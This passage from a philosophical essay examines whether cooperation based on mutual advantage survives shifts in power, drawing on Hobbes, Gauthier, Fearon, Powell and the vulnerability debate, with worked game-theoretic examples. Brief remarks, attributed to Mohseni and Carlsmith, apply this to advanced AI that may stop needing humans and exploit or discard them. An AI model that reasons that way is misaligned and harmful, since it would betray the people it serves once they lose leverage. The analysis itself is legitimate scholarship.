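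Uncertainty about the date weakens the backward reasoning, because neither party knows which season will be the last. If there is a fixed chance each season that the barn will be finished before the next, A discounts the future benefits of peace both for his impatience and for the chance that he will soon stop needing them. If his patience alone gives him a discount factor of 0.95, and P is still 1, he will keep the peace even with a 47 percent chance each season that his need will end. If P is already 2.8, he will keep it only if that chance is about 4 percent or less. So a party can tolerate less uncertainty about the future as its need for the other shrinks.

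But a known deadline brings the problem back. If both farmers are sure that the barn will be ready *within* ten years, even if they don't know which year, they know that no peaceful season can follow the tenth, and the backward reasoning starts from there. Uncertainty about when the need will end softens the problem only if there is always a real chance that the need will last another season.

### Promises from a rising power

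A party that expects to grow stronger can promise the other side good terms later in return for cooperation now. But it would have to keep that promise after it has grown stronger, when it has the least reason to. Fearon uses this *commitment problem* to explain why states go to war even though war destroys things they could have divided.

Suppose two countries share 100 units a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of that, and the winner would take the remaining 80 every year. Today the declining country has a 70 percent chance of winning, so a war is worth an average of 56 a year to it and 24 to the rising country. Both would do better with a permanent split of 60 to 40. But next year the rising country's chance of winning will go from 30 to 60 percent and stay there. It could then expect 48 a year from a war, so it won't settle for 40, and the declining country can count on at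 most 52.

The rising country can offer the whole 100 units this year as compensation. That gives the declining country 44 more than a war would this year, but 4 less than a war would in every later year. After eleven of those later years, the losses equal the gain. If the declining country's discount factor is above about 0.92, it attacks now, while it still has the advantage.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Bargaining fails when the amount one side can secure by force grows in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the amount the rising country can secure by force grows by 24, and the surplus is 20. Powell's exact condition discounts the later amount, which is why patience matters. He argues that the same condition explains several kinds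 of war that scholars had treated separately, including wars that begin because each side gains by striking first.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size, because a slow shift gives the rising country time to compensate the declining one. If the rising country's odds improved over six years, it could hand over all 100 units in each of those years. The declining country would then be 264 units ahead, and it would take 66 years of losing 4 units a year to cancel that gain.

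Neither country in the example is malicious, and neither misunderstands the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack. His main illustration is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria was vulnerable, but everyone could see that it would have reason to break the promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

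Cooperation based on mutual need can end before the need does, and the party about to become weaker may be the one to end it. Mohseni applies this to people who can still halt the development of more capable AI systems and may do so even when a binding promise from those systems would have made both sides better off.

The rising party can sometimes help itself by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, with a state that gained territory letting its rivals make gains too so that they would have less reason to attack it. Giving things to a rising power can be dangerous because they may make it stronger still. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it could not trust Stalin not to use them to press for more. A costly war followed, which Fearon thinks both sides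 had clearly wanted to avoid.

### Can the weak restore their leverage by combining?

When the miller had his own land but no guards, his deal with the only grower gave her 30 sacks. Suppose instead that there are three growers, the miller needs only one, and each can make 20 sacks alone. Any of them would work for 21 sacks, so they undercut one another until the one he hires gets barely more than 20 and he keeps almost 80. He still depends on growers as much as before, but any of the three will do. Mohseni proves the general version of this result, in which competing suppliers each get only their disagreement payoff, however much the buyer depends on what they supply.

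If the three growers bargain as a group, the miller has to pay 30 again. One of them works for him and the other two make 20 each on their own land. They split the total of 70 equally, so each gets about 23, a sixth more than without the coalition.

The coalition has also given the growers a prisoner's dilemma of their own. A grower who secretly takes the job for just under 30 can keep the whole payment, and the others find out too late. If the coalition then collapses and everyone returns to 20, each member needs a discount factor of about 0.67 to stay loyal under the grim-trigger condition. Hobbes assumed that weak people in the same danger could join together, but the miller can make this harder by offering one grower a special deal.

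Competition between stronger parties can partly substitute for a coalition of weaker ones. If two millers compete for a single grower who would add 40 sacks to the 60 a miller makes alone, they may bid her pay up to 40 sacks. Neither will ever pay more than she adds, so her maximum pay falls as they come to need her less.

A coalition has the same limit, because it restores the leverage that the weak lose by competing with one another but not the leverage they lose when nobody needs what they supply. Suppose the miller buys a machine and can make 80 sacks without any grower. A grower can make 20 alone, so the two produce no more together than they would apart. Even if every grower in the country joined a union, the miller would lose nothing if they withheld their labour.

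They could still combine to do harm. In Mohseni's model, the weaker party's leverage is the sum of what it can withhold and the damage it can do, with the damage measured as a share of what the stronger party can produce. Growers who can burn 10 sacks can destroy a tenth of the output of a miller who makes 100, but only a hundredth if the miller makes 1,000. To keep this leverage, the weaker party has to increase its capacity for harm as fast as the stronger party's output grows.

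A stronger party that has to guard against threats every year may also decide that removing the danger permanently would be less of a burden. Powell cites a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, when the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. Eisenhower apparently believed that he could deter a Soviet attack, but he worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely might drive the country to war, and he wondered whether it had a duty to start one at the best moment. So fear can lead the stronger party to treat the weaker one fairly, but only as long as the stronger party prefers fair treatment to a fight.

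### What if the strong become weak?

A stronger party may also hold back because it could need the weaker party again. Suppose farmer A's barn is complete and his P is 3, so he loses nothing when B raids. His discount factor is 0.9, and each season there is some chance that the barn will burn down for good, returning his P to 1. If A has kept the peace until then, he and B can go on getting 3 each, but if he has broken it, B will raid him forever and he will get 1.

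A does better to keep the peace if the chance of fire is above about 1.2 percent a season. A raid gains him 2 points only once, because B defends himself afterwards, but it makes him lose 2 points in every season after the fire.

If B is too weak to defend himself, A can take an extra 2 points every season for as long as the barn stands. A then does better by holding back only if the chance of fire is above about 11 percent a season. A possible reversal therefore protects the weaker party less when it is helpless and needs more protection, because the stronger party gives up more by holding back.

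Both figures hold only if B is still there after the fire, remembers how A treated him, and still has something to offer. They also treat the risk of fire as fixed, when A could spend his gains on a second barn or drive B off his land while he has the strength. Powell's account of bargaining suggests this is a serious possibility, since a party that is only temporarily strong has a motive to lock in its advantage before losing it. Hobbes drew the same conclusion when he called it absurd to release a weak enemy who might recover.

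The prospect of reversal can therefore lead A to treat B generously or to get rid of him, depending largely on what A expects B to do once their positions change. If A trusts B to return good treatment, being fair now works as insurance. If A thinks B will take what he can regardless, fairness offers A no protection, and a higher chance of reversal only gives him more reason to get rid of B first.

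## Can a disposition to keep agreements outlast the need for them?

The farmers and millers of the last section recalculate each season whether restraint benefits them. Most people instead keep promises because it is in their character, which they formed among people they needed. If that character lasts after the need ends, the weaker party has some protection even without leverage.

### Hobbes's Foole

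In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people must keep their covenants, and he attributes the opposing view to a character he calls the Foole. The Foole reasons that because everyone is responsible for his own preservation and contentment, it can't be against reason to break a covenant when doing so benefits him. The Foole thinks this is clearest when the benefit is big enough to free a man from worrying about what others can do to him.

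Hobbes's reply covers cases where the other side has already performed, or where some power can compel it to. He says that a man who cheats and profits has only been lucky, since he could not have counted on the outcome. He also argues that nobody can survive in a state of war without allies, and that people will accept a known covenant-breaker as an ally only by mistake.

Exclusion from an alliance hurts only someone who would have gained by joining it. Once Ana has her van and her second road, the whole valley could refuse to deal with her and she would lose nothing. Hobbes argues that a man who breaks faith to seize a kingdom can't reasonably expect to succeed, and that if he does, he teaches others to do the same to him. That argument applies only to risky attempts, so it gives Ana no reason to keep faith. She became independent honestly, by buying a van, and risks nothing by breaking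 her word now.

### Choosing a disposition

Gauthier at first thought that prudence could not answer the Foole. In *Morality and Advantage* he held that advantage could never justify accepting a real disadvantage, but in his 1983 lecture he says he was wrong. He now asked which disposition benefits a person, rather than which act does, as Hobbes had. *Morals by Agreement* (1986) develops this approach at length, arguing that moral principles are principles of rational choice and that people can expect to do better by sticking to them even when doing better isn't their main aim.

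Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximizer* always takes whichever action best serves his own goals, given what he expects others to do. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, as long as the terms are roughly fair and she expects to end up better off than if everyone had gone their own way. With anyone else she behaves like a straightforward maximizer. Gauthier means the argument to work even for someone who will face such a choice only once in her life, so she must have a reason to cooperate beyond protecting her reputation.

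Gauthier's argument works because other people respond to a person's disposition. He assumes that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. Koons (1994) lists translucency as one of two conditions for the argument. The other is that universal injustice leaves everyone worse off than universal justice would.

A game from the lecture can show how much depends on translucency. Two players each show heads (cooperate) or tails (defect). They get $2 each if both show heads and $1 each if both show tails. If they differ, the one who showed tails gets $3 and the one who showed heads loses $3.

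Suppose half the people a player meets are constrained maximizers. Two constrained maximizers recognise each other eight times in ten, and the rest of the time both play safe and show tails. One time in ten, a constrained maximizer takes a straightforward maximizer for one of her own kind and loses $3. Her expected payoff is

½(0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) + ½(0.1 × −3 + 0.9 × 1) = $1.20

A straightforward maximizer gets $3 from each constrained player he fools and $1 from everyone else:

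½(0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) + ½(1) = $1.10

So the constrained disposition pays, though not by much, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

| Share of constrained maximizers | Chance a cheat passes as honest | Constrained maximizer expects | Straightforward maximizer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | $1.20 | $1.10 |
| 50% | 20% | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| 80% | 10% | $1.56 | $1.16 |
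| 20% | 10% | $0.84 | $1.04 |

Gauthier accepts that the actual odds are an empirical matter. He expects would-be cooperators to get better at judging others' dispositions and showing their own, since they have so much to gain.

A clever egoist might prefer to fake the disposition. Gauthier grants that faking is sometimes worthwhile, but he thinks other people may be too good at detecting it, or the strain of keeping it up may be too great. This reply is weaker against a party much more capable than the people around it. For example, a player might always recognise cheats, and every constrained maximizer might recognise her as honest if she were. Honesty would then earn her $2 from each of them. Cheating would earn her $3 from each one she fools and $1 from each of the others, so she would do better by cheating if she could fool more than half.

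The philosopher Celeste Friend has raised a related concern that people can often read one another only as they come to trust each other. If she is right, a party that stops dealing with its neighbours may also become harder for them to read.

Even perfect translucency would not be enough if the stronger party no longer needed anyone. Suppose one player's circumstances improve until she gets $2 when both show tails. The others can see exactly what sort of person she is, but she can get $2 whether or not they trust her. Koons's other condition has failed, and she no longer gains anything by being the kind of person others will cooperate with.

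### The proviso and the bargain

A constrained maximizer keeps only agreements that are roughly fair, so Gauthier needs an account of fair terms. He begins with the *proviso*, a rule about the starting position that he adapts from John Locke. Under this rule, nobody may better their own position by worsening someone else's, except as far as necessary to avoid becoming worse off themselves. He measures better and worse against the no-interaction baseline.

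The proviso makes threats unprofitable. Ben's threat to block the lane would no longer count, so he would get $110 a week instead of $135. The miller's guards would no longer count either, so the grower would again get 30 sacks instead of 15. The miller's own land would still count, because he would have had it without her.

Gauthier then needs a rule for dividing the surplus, which he calls *minimax relative concession*. Each party compares what it gives up with the most it could have gained, and the right agreement makes the largest of these proportional concessions as small as possible. When either Ana or Ben could have taken the whole $100 surplus, each gives up half. Suppose, though, that Ben can gain no more than $40, because above that he would lose a pension. Gauthier's rule gives Ana about $71 and Ben about $29, so that each concedes about 29 percent. (The Nash solution would give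 Ben his full $40.)

Read literally, the proviso lets Ana shut Ben in by stacking crates in his lane once she has stopped needing him. This would harm him for her gain, but the proviso allows people to worsen others' situations to avoid being worse off than they would be if those others didn't exist. If Ben had never existed, Ana could have filled the lane with crates and nobody would have minded, so keeping it clear leaves her $5 a week worse off than she would be without him. She may not force him to pick her apples, because that would gain her something she couldn't have had if he didn't exist. The proviso is thus better at stopping the strong from using the weak than from pushing them aside.

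It is also unclear why a party that expects nothing from an agreement should observe the proviso. Gauthier treats observing it as a condition of getting other people's willing cooperation. Suppose one man has been beating another to make him work, and offers to stop if the other will keep working. Gauthier thinks the victim should hold out for better terms, because the offer starts from a position that the beatings created. But holding out gives the stronger man a reason to improve his offer only if he wants willing work enough to give something up for it.

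Gauthier himself admits that people with better technology will often be able to violate the proviso and still get the weaker side to go along. He calls going along *acquiescence*, to distinguish it from full compliance, and advises it when holding out would leave the weaker side with even less. He also concedes that his argument for the proviso assumes equally rational parties, an assumption that a gap in technology undermines. This concession is awkward because his book applies the theory to peoples at different levels of development.

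Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, quotes the philosopher Peter Vallentyne's summary of Gauthier's book. According to Vallentyne, Gauthier "explicitly takes the hard line" that animals, children, the severely disabled and future generations are not parties to the agreement, because they offer non-disabled adults nothing beyond what those adults can obtain unilaterally. By this standard, even a very useful person could fall outside the agreement if others could simply take what he has, as they could from Hume's powerless creatures.

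Gauthier was willing to leave vulnerable people out, though he expected readers to recoil. In a passage that Van Schoelandt also quotes, he asks what weight an objection from moral intuition can have if morality is to be part of the theory of rational choice. Other mutual advantage theorists have tried to bring vulnerable people back in.

### After the need ends

Farmer A's barn will end his need for peace after the tenth harvest. Suppose that B will also be unable to defend himself once the barn is built, so A could take an extra 2 points every season from then on. If A does whatever benefits him most at the time each season, both farmers raid from the start, and A gets 1 point a season for ten years when he could have had 3.

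Suppose instead that A could acquire a permanent disposition to keep the peace as long as B does, and that B could see that he had it. A would gain 2 points a season for ten seasons and then lose 2 points in every season after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gains are worth about 13 points to him at the outset and the losses about 7. He should therefore acquire the disposition, although he knows it will outlast his need for B. This is Gauthier's argument applied to a rising power, and it gives us reason to hope that restraint formed out of need could continue after the need ends.

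If A is very patient, however, a lasting promise leaves it worse off overall. When A's discount factor is above about 0.93, the endless losses outweigh the gains from the ten good years. Patience helped keep the peace between farmers who would always need each other, but here it makes a lasting promise worse for A, because most of the future comes after the need has ended.

A larger difficulty arises in the eleventh season, when A has had all his gains and only the losses remain. If he can drop the disposition then, it is prudent for him to do so. B can foresee this in the first season and has no reason to trust him. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, makes this objection about a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves second. Once the first player has cooperated, the second has nothing more to gain from the disposition, and the reasoning that led him to acquire it now favors dropping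 it. MacIntosh thinks Gauthier must therefore mean the disposition to be irrevocable.

The disposition could be a mechanism, such as a deep habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes a person cooperate whatever she wants at the time. MacIntosh argues that she has then arranged for herself to behave irrationally, and he expects her to chafe at it. Or she could have come to want to cooperate with other cooperators for its own sake. She then cooperates freely and rationally, but nothing constrains her, since she is doing what she most prefers. MacIntosh thinks the second reading fits Gauthier's argument better.

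Which reading is right matters a great deal for an agent that can revise itself. The agent will remove a mechanism as soon as it has the means and a motive. But if it judges the change by what it wants now, it has no such motive to remove a preference, because without the preference it would do less of something it values. MacIntosh says that a person who has really changed her preferences in this way has no further reason to abandon them. This is a better argument for persistence than an appeal to habit, because it would hold even if revision were easy.

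But a preference that was strong enough under mutual need may be too weak once that need is gone. MacIntosh requires only that the preference outweigh the gain from cheating. In the game of heads and tails that gain is $1, so a wish to play fair worth $1.50 to the player is enough. If she later grows powerful enough to gain $10 by cheating, she will cheat, even if her wish to play fair is as strong as before.

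The preference may also stop applying. In a passage MacIntosh quotes, Gauthier writes that a constrained maximizer cooperates "when she may actually expect to benefit". If Ana owes Ben for last week's haulage, she will pay him, because she benefited from that arrangement. But once he has nothing more to offer, she can't expect to benefit from any new agreement with him, so she can fill his lane with crates and still be a perfect constrained maximizer. Her disposition could therefore last her whole life without protecting him.

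A concern for Ben's welfare would go on protecting him after he was no longer needed. Gauthier thinks that people who benefit from fair cooperation tend to develop such a concern for their partners, especially when they do something together that none could do alone, like playing in an orchestra. This seems true of many people, who can't choose exactly what they come to care about. An agent that could choose its preferences exactly would have a prudential reason to choose a narrower preference that lapses when the benefit does, unless its partners could tell the difference and insisted on the broader concern.

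Ana's neighbours might well insist that she be someone who keeps agreements even with people she no longer needs. Suppose she no longer needs Ben but still needs a third neighbour, Carol, who can see how she treats him. Carol may be content with an Ana who is fair only to useful people if she expects always to be useful, but if she expects to end up in Ben's position, she will want better assurance before she commits to anything. Ana then has a reason to keep faith with neighbours she no longer needs, but only while she needs at least one person who worries about ending up like Ben.

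Changing one's character can also be hard in itself. Gauthier suggests that a person who has adopted honesty may find that they "can not" cast it aside. That is true of many people, but where the change is merely hard, the difficulty may only delay it. If becoming someone who shuts in a neighbour would cause Ana distress equivalent to losing $1,000, a gain of $5 a week would make up for it in 200 weeks.

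Edward McClennen offers a different defence, which doesn't rely on dispositions being hard to change. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 2009) argues that a rational person can resolve on a plan and carry it out because she resolved on it. MacIntosh asks why she should keep to the plan if, when the time comes, she would still prefer what she could get by breaking it. A defender can reply that people who can't keep their resolutions do worse over their lives than people who can. That is a good reason for A to be resolute in the first season, but by the eleventh he already has what his resolve gained him.

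In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier later held that it is rational to go on with a plan as long as one does better by it than if one had never adopted it. Ignoring discounting, A gained 20 points from ten peaceful seasons, so he could rationally keep a promise even if he later lost up to 20 points by it. If he promised to hold back for ever, at a loss of 2 points a season, he would eventually lose more than he had gained. By this test, the weaker party can count on some restraint from a stronger party that no longer needs it, but only until the stronger party's losses match its earlier gains.

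### Carlsmith's objections

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes much in Gauthier but has raised four objections to his theory. One concerns whether an act is rational because it comes from a disposition that was rational to acquire. Carlsmith imagines an eccentric who pays ten million dollars to anyone who presses a button. For the next four hours, the button makes the person tear out a handful of hair whenever somebody shouts "Eureka!". Pressing the button is sensible, but Carlsmith leans towards thinking that tearing out the hair isn't rational once the money is safe.

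Gauthier also asks people to honour a bargain they never made, because they would have made it in a hypothetical situation. Carlsmith points out that a person would have accepted countless silly deals in some situation or other, so an egoist needs to know why this one binds him. Gauthier's answer, in a 2013 restatement, was that living by the terms people would have agreed to brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. He had by then replaced constrained maximization with *Pareto-optimization*, named after the economists' term for an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. But an egoist may not care whether society resembles a voluntary association, and one who needs nobody else has even less reason to care.

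Carlsmith also objects to Gauthier's treatment of threats. Gauthier argues that threats don't affect a rational bargain, because carrying one out would leave the threatener worse off than backing down. But elsewhere he lets people bind themselves to acts that go against their interests when being bound benefits them, and Carlsmith doesn't see why they couldn't bind themselves to threats in the same way. MacIntosh mentions that Gauthier had earlier defended a similar view, that nuclear retaliation could be rational if it had been rational to form the intention to retaliate. The 1994 test rules that out, since someone who carries out a failed threat does worse than if he had never made it. But it doesn't rule out the miller seizing the grower's field before the talks begin, when he benefits from doing so. If the proviso doesn't bind him, he has every reason to exploit her first and negotiate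 afterwards.

Carlsmith also doubts that missing out on a bargain is the right kind of reason not to beat up a homeless man, though contractualists have pressed this complaint harder than he does. His firmest objection is that Gauthier ties what people are owed too closely to their power. He describes two men, Big and Little, who can each produce either one happy day for himself or two for the other. If both give, both get two. But Big is an egoist and can get three happy days by burning Little alive, so he does. If Little could offer only 1.1 days, Big would burn him for 1.2. The proviso doesn't protect Little, because it covers only people who mean to cooperate with each other, and Big would rather burn him.

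Carlsmith worries that advanced AI systems could one day be to people what Big is to Little. He thinks it is wishful to expect such systems to become fair-minded partners just because they are clever enough to follow an argument like Gauthier's.

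## Can mutual advantage protect people who cannot contribute?

Many philosophers think Gauthier's willingness to leave out people with nothing to offer is reason enough to reject any theory like his. They call this the *vulnerability objection*, and Eriksson (2024) says it has often been seen as the most serious criticism of justice as mutual advantage.

Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, explains the objection with four people. A, B and C can all benefit one another by cooperating, but D can't add anything the others value. If justice is whatever rules the cooperators would accept for their own gain, A, B and C owe D no share of what they produce, even if D will starve without it. The argument runs as follows:

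- Justice consists of rules that each party gains by following, provided that others follow them.
- Only people who add to the cooperative surplus have a claim of justice to a share of it. This is the *Contribution Requirement*.
- Vulnerable people cannot add to the surplus.
- So nobody owes vulnerable people a share as a matter of justice.
- But a theory that denies them every benefit of justice is not an acceptable theory of justice.

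The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf defines vulnerable people as those who cannot contribute to the surplus through their own efforts, including infants, old people with dementia, and people born with severe and permanent disabilities. Eriksson adds that nearly everyone can contribute something, and that what matters is whether they add more than they need to take out. By this test, someone who can grow 3 sacks of grain a year but needs 5 to live is vulnerable. People can also be vulnerable because, like Hume's powerless creatures, they pose no threat to anyone.

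Everyone is vulnerable some of the time. In *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Van Schoelandt remarks that very few societies seem to think people lose their claims to justice when they fall asleep. Sleepers are an easy case for the theory because they can help or harm others again once they wake. Vanderschraaf tries to extend the same protection to people who will never be able to help or harm others.

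### The Provider-Recipient Game

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), Vanderschraaf argues that mutual advantage theory doesn't need the Contribution Requirement. The theory implies that people who keep the rules can expect restraint from others and people who break the rules will lose it. Some people can do neither, so the theory leaves open how others should treat them. His book *Strategic Justice* (2019) uses an indefinitely repeated game, the Provider-Recipient Game, to show that self-interested people could include them.

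As Eriksson describes the game, members of a community meet in pairs, with new partners each round. One member of each pair, the provider, produces a good and decides how much of it to share. An *active* recipient can accept or reject the offer, and rejecting it destroys the whole good. An *inactive* recipient can do nothing, so the provider can safely keep everything. Roles are assigned at random each round, so a provider in one round may be inactive in the next.

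The provider's need to stay in good standing with everyone else protects an inactive recipient. Every member starts out innocent and becomes guilty if she offers an innocent partner less than half of her good. Providers offer half to innocent recipients and nothing to guilty ones. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject every offer from a guilty one. So a provider who gives nothing to an innocent inactive recipient gains in that round, but later partners punish her. Economists call this *community enforcement*, and Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) study how much people need to know about one another's past conduct for it to work.

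Suppose, purely for illustration, that a village has one permanently inactive person for every ten contributors. A whole good is worth 10 to whoever has it, and half is worth 7, because the first few loaves of bread matter more than the last few. In 100 rounds, a contributor is a provider 55 times. She meets an active recipient in 25 of those rounds, a temporarily inactive one in 20, and a permanently inactive one in 10. In the other 45 rounds she is a recipient, active in 25 and temporarily inactive in 20.

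| Whom providers share with | Contributor's total over 100 rounds | Permanently inactive person's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (and recipients let them keep it all) | 550 | 0 |
| Active recipients only | 650 | 0 |
| Everyone | 700 | 700 |
| Everyone except permanently inactive people | 730 | 0 |

Sharing with everyone gives contributors more points than sharing only with active recipients. A contributor loses 3 points in each of the 30 rounds when she meets an inactive partner, or 90 in all, but gains 7 points in each of the 20 rounds when she is ill, or 140 in all.

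Each provider must also have a reason to follow the rule when she meets someone helpless. If she keeps the whole good, she gets 10 instead of 7. From then on she is guilty, and can enjoy a good only when she is a provider with an inactive partner, which happens in 30 rounds out of 100 and gives her an average of 3 points a round. This is the farmers' problem again, with a temptation of 10, a reward of 7 and a punishment of 3, so she will share if her discount factor is at least

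(10 − 7)/(10 − 3) ≈ 0.43

A moderately patient provider will therefore share with someone who can never repay her, to keep her standing with the people who can.

Eriksson reports one figure from Vanderschraaf's own analysis. He considers a provider who is unlucky enough to meet only inactive recipients whenever she provides. She still does better under a rule of sharing with everyone than under a rule of sharing only with active recipients, provided that she is inactive herself more than 0.2929 of the time. A simple calculation produces the same number. Let *z* be the fraction of rounds in which she is inactive, and suppose she is a provider in all the others. Let *h* be the value of half a good as a fraction of the value of a whole one. If everyone shares with everyone, she gets *h* in every round. If providers share only with active recipients, she gets 1 whenever she provides and nothing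 when she is inactive, for an average of 1 − *z*. Sharing with everyone is therefore better for her when

*z* > 1 − *h*

If half a good is worth the square root of one-half, or about 0.7071 of the whole, the inclusive rule benefits a provider once her chance of falling ill exceeds about 0.2929. This threshold is lower when a small share matters more to someone who has nothing.

### Why share with people who will never be providers?

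Eriksson accepts that the game shows why providers would share with people who are temporarily ill. But she argues that providers could do better by sharing with everyone except the permanently inactive, which would leave the "same size of the pie, but fewer people to share with". In the village, each contributor gains 30 points over 100 rounds by leaving those people out.

Vanderschraaf can reply that he meant to show only that self-interested people *can* agree to include everyone, not that they will. Eriksson answers that people who choose a rule that benefits them less, when a better one is available, aren't acting from self-interest. A defender of the inclusive rule must either attribute another motive to them, such as altruism, or show that including everyone benefits them after all. The punishments don't explain the choice, because a suitable system of punishment can sustain almost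 any behaviour among self-interested people. Eriksson asks why they would choose a system that punishes them for neglecting people they have no use for.

Eriksson also thinks Vanderschraaf brings a moral judgment into his theory by asking people to contribute only if they can. Vanderschraaf criticises Gauthier for something similar, because Gauthier's bargainers start from a position that already respects property rights. If Eriksson is right, the game shows how self-interested people could uphold a decent rule but not why they would adopt it.

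The objection is strongest when contributors can easily tell who will never contribute. If they can't, they have to share with all inactive people or none. In a village like this one, where contributors are ill in 20 rounds out of 100, sharing with all inactive people benefits contributors as long as they meet a permanently inactive partner in fewer than about 27 rounds out of 100. Even when contributors can identify the permanently inactive, excluding them gains each contributor only 0.3 points a round. If identifying them takes more than 0.3 points a round from each contributor, contributors do better by sharing with everyone.

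Eriksson suggests that such costs may explain why people evolved the intuition that they should share with the vulnerable. But she thinks people with permanent and severe disabilities are usually fairly easy to identify today. If this explanation is right, a party that became better at judging who would be useful to it would have less reason to include everyone.

Contributors might also worry about becoming permanently inactive. Under the exclusive rule, a contributor averages 7.3 points a round until that happens and nothing afterwards, compared with 7 throughout under the inclusive rule. She should prefer the inclusive rule if she expects to spend more than about 4 percent of her remaining rounds permanently inactive. Many people face a risk of about that size in old age. But contributors could cover this risk for fewer points by insuring one another, and they could still leave out people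 disabled from birth, who never had a chance to join.

### Do vulnerable people contribute after all?

Some philosophers reply that the people called vulnerable in this debate contribute more than its participants assume. Eriksson examines several versions of this reply and agrees that they bring many more people within the scope of justice. Stephen Hawking, for example, was severely disabled and made great contributions to physics. Whether someone who can't walk can work depends partly on whether a building has stairs or ramps. But on a mutual advantage view, contributors have reason to build a ramp or provide rehabilitation only if they gain more from the work it makes possible than it costs them.

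Other versions appeal to less tangible contributions. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that disabled people can strengthen trust throughout a society. Eriksson doubts that this would make it worthwhile for others to give them a share, because people don't have to be disabled to be trusting, and some disabled people aren't. A person might also offer love and companionship. Eriksson finds it implausible that someone's food should depend on making a provider feel loved, and she points out that the provider could abuse that person without risking anything. Parents who love a disabled child may insist that others provide for the child, but they will usually die before the child does.

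Obeying the law could also count as a contribution, since even a very disabled person can refrain from theft. But contributors gain little from the restraint of someone who could do them little harm, so they have little reason to reward it. And if they owe only the same restraint in return, a person who can't work may still starve.

These replies show that people often underestimate what others can do. However, each reply extends justice to people because they are useful, so their protection lasts only as long as their usefulness outweighs the burden of protecting them. A stronger party that can do more for itself will find fewer of these contributions worth what it must give in return.

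### Is it enough that the vulnerable can be included?

Van Schoelandt separates three objections that critics often treat as one. The first is that a mutual advantage theory cannot protect vulnerable people. A single example of a mutual advantage society that protects them is enough to refute this, and he thinks Vanderschraaf's game provides one. The second is that the theory protects them only in some circumstances and cannot guarantee it. He accepts that mutual advantage theorists can't offer a guarantee, so they have to argue that no conception of justice should have to provide one. The third is that a society based on mutual advantage probably won't protect them. He thinks this calls for further research into what makes inclusion more or less likely.

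Jeppe von Platz argues in *The silver bullet* (2022) that answering the vulnerability objection requires a guarantee. He says the objection was always that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in *all* relevant situations, so a game in which self-interested people show that concern in *some* situations doesn't answer it.

Von Platz's objection seems right about how a theory can judge people who behave unjustly, though it would be too much to ask any theory to guarantee that they behave justly. As with Ben's lane, a contractualist can say that abandoning disabled people wrongs them, while a strict mutual advantage theorist can't call it an injustice once including them no longer benefits the others.

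Van Schoelandt also distinguishes receiving the benefits of justice from having a claim to them. In the game, each provider shares with a helpless partner because other providers will otherwise punish her. If they stopped caring whether she shared, the helpless partner would have no grounds in the game for a complaint against her. The arrangement is a little like a law that protects horses from cruelty only because cruelty upsets the neighbours.

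Vanderschraaf has the opposite worry, that the theory might include too much. He argues that without the Contribution Requirement, a mutual advantage society might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures. Both worries arise because a punishment system that can protect almost anyone does not itself give a reason to protect one group rather than another.

### Sugden's defence of Hume

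In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (2019), the economist Robert Sugden says he thinks the vulnerability objection misunderstands Hume's aim. He reads Hume's earlier *Treatise* as a work of psychology that tries to explain why people feel bound by the rules of property and promising, which were customarily called "justice". Hume explained the duties to care for children and relieve the poor by natural feelings of humanity instead, and Sugden argues that Hume thought these duties could bind just as strictly. Hume wrote that a rich man has a moral obligation to give some of his surplus to people in need, and British parishes at the time had a legal duty to support the destitute out of local property taxes.

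This makes humanity seem more binding than it did on Zagorac's reading, where much of it was optional. Parish relief shows that people can turn a humane feeling into an enforceable duty. But a parish could collect from a reluctant landowner only because the law had more power than he did.

Vanderschraaf's game builds on Sugden's earlier Mutual Aid Game, which models a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker was too sick to work, the others took up a collection for him. In the model, one randomly chosen worker falls sick each period, and the others decide whether to contribute. Everyone begins in good standing. A worker who fails to give to a sick colleague in good standing loses his own good standing, and regains it by contributing the next time he is due to. If the game is likely enough to continue, and the help is worth much more to the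 sick worker than it costs the others, each worker does best by contributing.

Suppose some members of the group fall sick as often as the others but can never contribute. If the rule treats them as always in good standing, and there aren't too many of them, each worker still does best by contributing when one of these members is sick.

Sugden agrees with Vanderschraaf that such a rule can last, but he denies that the relationship between the workers and the vulnerable members is mutually advantageous. Two farmers who each need help with the harvest could tacitly agree to help each other, but a farmer who can help would not make such an agreement with one who never could. Sugden thinks people include the vulnerable for other reasons. One is that once everyone accepts that healthy workers should contribute, it is a small step to thinking that healthy workers should contribute *if they can*.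 Another is that it would be inhumane to set up a vital form of insurance and then exclude people who can't pay through no fault of their own.

Once the rule exists, each worker also has a selfish reason to follow it. Sugden asks what more anyone could want, and he isn't sure why it would matter whether we call it a rule of justice. His account fits the game better than Vanderschraaf's. In it, the workers cover people who can't contribute out of humanity, and each worker pays because the workers need one another.

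### A provider who needs no other provider

Suppose one villager, Nora, builds a large granary and hires guards. She has food when she is ill, and nobody can destroy what she produces, so she loses less than she used to if the other villagers decide she is guilty. The table below assumes that she would still average 7 points a round by keeping the rule. The last column shows how likely others must be to find out about a refusal if her discount factor is 0.9.

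| Nora's average per round once others shun her | Discount factor she needs in order to share | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
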